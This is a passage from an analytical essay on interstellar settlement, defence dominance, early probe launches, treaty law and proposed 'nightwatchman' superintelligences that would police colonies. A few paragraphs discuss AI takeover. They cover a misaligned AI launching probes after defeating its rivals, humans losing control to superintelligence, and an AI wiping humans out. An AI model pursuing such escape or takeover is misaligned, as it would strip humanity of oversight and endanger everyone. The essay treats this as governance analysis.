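*Space races* assumes that nobody can profitably take territory that someone else holds. Sandberg's reason is that a defender able to convert matter into energy could follow a scorched-earth policy, wasting its resources so that an invader gains nothing by invading. He adds that this deters only invaders who want the resources. It wouldn't deter people who wanted to stop what the probes were doing, since they might prefer an empty galaxy to one full of suffering.

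In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who is not a physicist, argues in more detail that defenders have the advantage. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which each side is technologically mature and uses the energy of its whole galaxy, and considers three kinds of attack.

Lasers arrive without warning because no signal can travel faster than their light. Solar collectors across a galaxy could together focus about 10^35 watts on a region a few hundred kilometres across. Blowing the Earth apart takes roughly 10^32 joules, which by these figures a direct hit would deliver in about a millisecond, not the ten microseconds Millidge gives. Aiming is difficult because an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets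 follow predictable paths, but a habitat that changes course at random could be anywhere in an enormous volume by the time the beam arrives.

Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards moving targets, but they are still slower than light. A defender who saw one leave Andromeda at 90% of light speed would have more than a quarter of a million years to prepare. The defender can make it miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course. This takes far less energy than the launch did.

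Any fleet sent to replace an earlier generation of probes would have to brake before arriving, as the original probes did, and this would point a bright exhaust at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years. The ships that survived would then face an established industry, while their own resupply would take millions of years.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually spend more than it could gain, and that a mature civilisation would be extremely hard to dislodge from its galaxy. To be this safe, the defenders would have to take hydrogen out of their stars and spread it among billions of moving habitats, so that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". They would also have to give up dense centres of computing, which would slow their thinking.

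MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, meaning they are much easier to hold than to take, whoever receives them in the initial allocation could keep them indefinitely. Giving each system to whoever reached it first would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial allocation.

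Millidge's argument only partly supports this conclusion, because MacAskill writes about star systems and Millidge finds a strong advantage for defenders only between galaxies. Within a galaxy, information is years or centuries old rather than millions of years old, lasers are far more dangerous, and defenders keep only a small advantage. Dividing the Milky Way among several owners could therefore be much less stable than giving each galaxy a single owner.

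The defender in Millidge's argument also has an entire galaxy and has had time to prepare it. A newly landed probe has a few grams of machinery and, some decades later, a swarm of collectors around a star whose position anyone can predict. If a rival landed 1,000 years after the first probe, the first colony could have spread at most 1,000 light-years. Millidge accepts that a first strike using few resources could destroy a young civilisation, and expects short wars wherever two groups of settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time.

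People at home would have a further advantage over Millidge's attacker, because they might know where the probes were going and when they were due. They could send steerable projectiles to arrive soon after the landing, without first waiting millions of years to see the colony. They would still have to find the colony among hundreds of billions of stars. *Colder Wars*, an online essay, is more pessimistic about space conflict in general, predicting that deterrence will fail and that pre-emptive strikes are "nigh-guaranteed". The two positions are compatible if most strikes hit young settlements.

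Even for mature defenders, the argument depends on other assumptions. Millidge excludes faster-than-light travel and unknown sources of energy, and says that the argument can't be relied on if they exist. Millidge also sets aside espionage and assumes that the defenders are unified enough to resist persuasion, which would suit fixed-goal machines better than societies whose values have drifted apart. Rob Wiblin, who retold Millidge's argument for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, points out that an attacker with a specific demand might use fewer resources by negotiating or trading for it than by using force. Probes with fixed goals could accept such a deal if it served those goals, so their owners might change their behaviour while keeping the same values.

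### Rivals from elsewhere

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition in roughly a billion years from "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand and hold what they take. On that view, no power from Earth can lock anything in forever.

The lack of visible aliens is only weak evidence against this. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, modelled 81 scenarios in which some civilisations expand between galaxies, using the apparently untouched state of the Milky Way as a constraint. In nearly all the plausible scenarios, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilisation is at a cosmological distance. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, found that we might see none even if expanding life already filled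 a substantial part of the universe, because light from a fast expansion arrives only a little ahead of the expansion itself. In Ord's example, a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when it first became visible here.

A meeting with aliens would stop the expansion, but it wouldn't necessarily change anything in the galaxies already settled. If Millidge is right about defence, each side would keep its galaxies, and the values there could last as long as they would have otherwise. Hanson's objection would then limit the size of a lock-in more than its duration. The reduction in size could be very large. If aliens closed in from every direction after a billion years, an expansion at nearly the speed of light would have reached about four million galaxies, or roughly one in 4,500 of those that Ord counts as affectable.

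How soon two expanding civilisations would meet depends on how common they are, which nobody knows. MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our region if all life on Earth died out. Sandberg notes that if expanding civilisations are rare enough, the distance at which two of them would meet lies beyond the horizon, so neither would ever reach the other.

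## Would anyone launch too early, and could rules prevent it?

A launch is too early if it happens before people have settled what they want the universe used for. The temptation to launch early depends partly on how much would be lost by waiting.

### The price of waiting

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom gave a reason to settle space quickly but argued that safety should come first. On his lowest estimate, which assumes ordinary biological humans living around the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling it means about 10^14 fewer potential lives. But the resources will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas a catastrophe would waste all of it. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of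 more than ten million years.

Galaxies also slip out of reach in the meantime. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes that left now at 99% of light speed could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, out to 13.3 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens that reach by roughly one light-year, and the thin shell of space lost contains about one galaxy:

3 × (1 ÷ 13.3 billion) × 4.13 billion ≈ 0.9.

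A million years of delay would put nearly a million galaxies out of reach, but only about 0.02% of the total. If engineers used the time to raise the probes' speed from 80% to 99% of light speed, the probes could reach more than five times as many galaxies.

These numbers support William MacAskill's proposal for a long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity works out its values before it does anything irreversible. In *What We Owe the Future*, he says it would be worth spending many centuries on this before people lock in any values or spread to the stars. On the figures above, humanity would lose about 0.002% of the reachable galaxies by waiting even a thousand centuries.

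The best argument for launching early is that spreading out makes a civilisation safer, which matters more than the galaxies lost by waiting. If civilisation runs a one in 10,000 risk per century of destroying itself, the expected loss is thousands of times larger than the loss from cosmic expansion over the same century. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy a civilisation confined to a few stars, and that war could destroy one confined to a single galaxy, so a society that cared only about survival might still choose to disperse.

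Much of that protection is available within the solar system, though. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves describe a civilisation spread across one solar system as far more resilient than one on a single planet. People in settlements that close can still argue with one another and change course, so the settlements add safety without fixing anyone's values. They would give less protection against a hostile AI, but distant colonies wouldn't give much either if the AI could launch faster probes after them.

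### Why rivals might not wait

Humanity as a whole would lose little by waiting a long time to launch, but a group that expects someone else to launch first could lose a lot. Armstrong and Sandberg examine motives to explain why alien civilisations would expand, and they apply the same reasoning to humans. Only some members of a society need to want expansion, and Armstrong and Sandberg name utilitarians who want to spread value, space enthusiasts and certain religious groups. As the energy available to everyone grows, such groups come closer to being able to launch probes themselves. Criminals or persecuted minorities might launch just to escape, since a few very fast probes aimed at the edge of the reachable universe could get away for good.

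People who want the universe left alone also have a motive to launch early. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, the surest way for a dominant group to stop others from escaping is to reach every destination first, with "police probes" that sit quietly and block unauthorised changes. A civilisation that controlled all its own members might do the same out of fear of aliens. Each side might prefer an empty universe, but launching takes few resources, and each knows that the other could decide to launch first as a precaution.

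Olson expects small, dogmatic groups to launch first. A launch offers its backers almost nothing tangible in their lifetimes, and even a snapshot from the nearest large galaxy would take at least five million years to arrive. He thinks it can instead offer them a sense of purpose, a place in a cosmic story with a moral mission. Because "it's no good changing your mind after the launch", the group would need near-certainty about its mission, so it would recruit believers and purge doubters. It would also need secrecy, because any particular vision for the universe would have more opponents than supporters. Olson concludes that such a project would drift towards becoming a cult even if it didn't start as one.

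This account of incentives is plausible, but it isn't an evidence-based forecast, and it assumes that launching a probe will take few enough resources for a few well-placed people to divert. Nobody could dismantle Mercury in secret, but a single probe needs far less. A 5-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed carries about 2.7 × 10^18 joules of kinetic energy, which is less than half a percent of what the world uses in a year. To brake the probe, its builders would still need kilograms of antimatter, which nobody can make today, although a slower probe to a nearby star could do without it. Once there, the replicator could build solar collectors and launch the main fleet out of sight.

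If Olson is right, the groups most likely to launch early are also the most likely to want their values to be permanent. People who doubted their own values would have reasons to wait, or at least to give the probes a receiver for updates. An early launch would therefore tend to spread values that are both unfinished and unusually rigid.

In *Space races*, Sandberg finds that a group expecting better technology may do best to wait for it, because later, faster probes can overtake earlier ones. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A group with more resources than its rivals has even less reason to hurry, and rational competitors might all wait until technological maturity. But the richest group wins a race that starts then, so Sandberg adds that weaker groups, which can foresee this, may do better with a stealthy early launch.

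Olson draws a much darker conclusion from the same fact about overtaking. A group that has launched slow probes can protect its claim only by preventing everyone else from launching faster ones later. He can't think of many "nice" ways to do that, and warns that a truly committed group might try to leave a "poison pill" for the rest of humanity. The danger is greatest if the group can't expect a second chance. A sect that expects a police raid next month can't wait for better engines the way a government confident of still being in power in a century can.

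Patience would also be harder if the engineering moved faster than the ethics. Engineers can test whether a motor or a shield works, and AI could speed up that work enormously. Nobody has a comparable test for whether humanity has found the right values, and more intelligence won't necessarily make people with conflicting interests agree. Fast probes will therefore probably be possible before people agree on what to do with them. Nobody knows how much earlier, partly because people rarely work out how hard a particular futuristic technology would be to build, as Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues. It proposes self-replicating interstellar probes as an example to study.

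An AI with goals that nobody intended might also launch the probes. Olson finds this unlikely, because an instruction to stay within a small region of space should be much easier to get right than an instruction to make everyone happy. That argument is fair if developers can write an AI's goals down as instructions, but less reassuring if goals emerge from training in ways that developers can't fully inspect. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, expects humans to lose effective control if companies keep racing to build superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way. An AI that had already defeated its rivals on Earth would not need to launch before the technology was mature. If it waited, its probes would be the hardest of all to overtake.

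### Bans, shares and the Outer Space Treaty

The simplest remedy is a temporary ban on settlement beyond the solar system. Olson objects that the ban would have to hold every year, because a single successful launch would defeat it. If opposition to expansion prevailed for 1,000 years and then briefly lapsed, one probe launched during the lapse would leave the cosmos in the same state as if the ban had never existed. He thinks opponents of settlement would therefore end up sending their own probes to block it.

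He overstates this a little. A ban that delays the first launch by 1,000 years gives people that time to improve their values and their engines, and they could still overtake a crude probe that escaped the ban if they noticed it soon enough. If a probe left for a star ten light-years away at half the speed of light, pursuers travelling at 99% of light speed would have only about ten years to set off and still arrive first.

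80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that serious delays may require more international agreement than is feasible, given the commercial and military interests at stake. It describes settling beforehand how to divide property, resolve disputes and restrict weapons in space as more promising. An agreed division removes part of the reason to race, since a group that trusts the agreement doesn't need to hurry to claim its share. It also lets people who disagree about values sign the same treaty, because they only have to agree on who gets what. No single launcher would then decide for everyone, though each owner could still lock in values within its own share.

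One reason to set rules early is Sandberg's warning in *Space races* that nobody can enforce coordination once settlers are far apart, so bad ground rules, or none at all, could lead to enormous waste. Most of the value may lie in using resources in the very distant future, when the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. On that view, settlers who used up everything early could lose a factor of 10^30.

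The balance of power may also shift before any negotiation is complete. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system and make its advantage last. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) suggests that SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. A country in that position would have little need to bargain over shares, although it might prefer a deal to a fight with rivals who can jam satellites and strike launch sites. *On owning galaxies* is sceptical of bargaining over space at all, arguing that a superintelligence could have many preferences that would lead it to wipe humans out, leaving nobody to claim a galaxy.

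Existing law does little to prevent an early launch. The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) describes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, together with agreements on rescue, liability and registration, as the backbone of international space law. The treaty bars states from appropriating any part of outer space by claims of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on celestial bodies, and requires states to consult one another before activities that might cause harmful interference. As *Influencing United Nations space governance* notes, states must authorise and supervise the private companies in their jurisdiction, so a company couldn't lawfully launch a replicator without a government's approval.

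But nothing in the treaty forbids a self-replicating probe as such. It declares exploration and use free to all states, and governments disagree about whether extracting resources amounts to appropriation. Dismantling a whole planet would be much harder to justify under the treaty than mining a little of it, but a probe that settled another galaxy could use everything there without claiming sovereignty. A state can also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, long before it could finish dismantling Mercury, which takes about 31 years in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, call the treaty "deeply aspirational" and weakly enforced. It has no inspectors to look for replicators, and no court could order one back.

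### A nightwatchman on every probe

If no authority on Earth can police distant colonies, an AI sent with each probe might do so. *AI 2040* recommends a deal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence to 2040. Its supplement on space governance, which the AI Futures Project classes as speculative, suggests that every probe sent to another star system might have to carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence. This AI would stop the colony from sending out probes to seize resources that belong to others. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that only protects people's rights. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had earlier proposed such an AI as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, assuming developers had basically solved the problem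 of building trustworthy AI.

Forethought argued in August 2026 that enforcement would have to be local and prevent violations rather than punish them afterwards. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would then have little reason to send a punitive expedition. But the defensive advantage that would let colonies live in peace would also keep neighbours from stopping a colony that abused its own inhabitants.

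Forethought wants to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale and wasteful races for territory, but its most unusual concern is that one colony could destroy all the others. Jordan Stone has catalogued ways this might happen, all scientifically uncertain. One is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, someone might be able to trigger a collapse to a lower one. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, destroying every particle in its path, and no warning could arrive before it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

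Stone's risks complicate the worry about fixed values. If millions of colonies are free to change, one might eventually do something that kills everyone. The obvious way to prevent this is to fix at least some rules permanently, and the nightwatchman is an attempt to fix as few as possible.

The nightwatchman would hold overwhelming power in its star system but use it only for a short list of tasks, leaving everything else to the inhabitants. It would monitor heavy industry, audit how people used computing power, and check that any new superintelligence either shared its goals or couldn't interfere with it. Every departing probe would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman and follow rules against racing. People could also ask it to enforce contracts between distant systems. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to create blissful minds for Andy in Andromeda, who agrees to run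 copies of Earl in return. Without a trusted monitor at each end, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he learned that Andy had cheated. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for public goods, though Forethought is less sure about that.

"Legitimate authorities" could update the rules. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, every nightwatchman would adopt it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, a warning would go out to the others. Distance makes both very slow. A vote that included Andromeda would take at least five million years, for the proposal to get there and the ballots to come back. The most distant colonies would eventually stop receiving messages. A warning about a new weapon could arrive long after someone else had invented it independently. Forethought expects scientists to identify the physical dangers before the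 first probes leave, so that such updates won't be needed. The need to identify those dangers first is a reason to delay settlement until close to technological maturity, and Forethought suggests such a delay may be desirable.

Forethought wants the expected number of nightwatchman failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. Keeping that number to 0.01 across the 4 × 10^15 settled systems in the earlier example would require each nightwatchman to have only about a 1 in 4 × 10^17 chance of ever failing. Backups and mathematically verified software might achieve that for random faults, but they wouldn't help if the designers had verified the wrong rule. Even a simple-sounding rule, such as a ban on torture, needs a definition of suffering that covers artificial minds.

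Forethought admits that if all nightwatchmen were identical, one bug would affect every system at once. Using different designs reduces that risk but makes it more likely that at least some systems are exposed. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every system is exposed. With 100 designs, on average 1% of systems would still be exposed, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 63%. Diversity is therefore a good defence against a bug that would ruin everything at once, but not against vacuum decay, which could start from a single unguarded system.

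Forethought also calls the proposal "a lock-in event". A code that is too broad or too hard to change could close off moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous groups evade or rewrite it. Forethought argues that the alternatives lock in more, and that people should settle the final code only after careful reflection. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had isolated the galaxies. That would confine any later disaster to one region, but leave nobody to prevent mass suffering there. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal unless engineers could strongly guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

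The proposal does not solve the problem of the first launch. Forethought notes that a nightwatchman sent after an unsupervised probe might never catch up, or might find a colony too strong to control. Every capable probe would therefore have to carry a nightwatchman from the start, so someone would already need the power to stop all unapproved launches from the solar system.

A commenter on Forethought's essay suggested learning by experiment as well as by reflection. People's resources would grow tenfold at a time within the solar system, with a pause after each step to see what went wrong. The commenter estimated that it would take about seven more steps for each person to have a full share of the energy from a swarm of collectors around the Sun. This approach would expose some failures while they were small and close enough to fix, but it couldn't reproduce the delays of governing across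 light-years.

### Who would enforce the wait?

Robin Hanson objects that a power able to make everyone wait could itself freeze values. In the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he describes a common hope that if the world coordinated, people could take control of evolution and history and make society whatever they wanted. That power would remain after the period of reflection was supposed to end. To prevent even one escape, the enforcers would have to watch every laboratory and factory that might build a replicator, perhaps for centuries. They would also strongly influence who decided when humanity had reflected enough. Letting ships leave would end their control, so they would always have a reason to ask for more time.

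MacAskill comes closest to answering Hanson with what he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He compares it to the paradox of tolerance, where a liberal society may have to suppress those who would destroy it. Rules that protect free debate and keep any one group from taking over differ in kind from rules about what everyone must value. But anyone who makes this reply accepts much of Hanson's point. Someone has to interpret the protective rules, and an AI that enforced them perfectly could preserve a bad interpretation just as well as a good one.

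A ban enforced from Earth is at least easier to reverse than a probe launch, because the people who live under it are close enough to protest, vote or rebel. That advantage would be lost if the enforcers handed the job to AIs that nobody could overrule. One safeguard would be to let the ban expire unless several independent powers renewed it. Expiry dates, however, create the gaps that Olson warns about, when a single group could launch. The gap would be less dangerous if, as soon as the ban expired, an agreement took effect that divided up space and required every probe to accept later corrections. But somebody would still have to enforce that requirement on the first group to launch.
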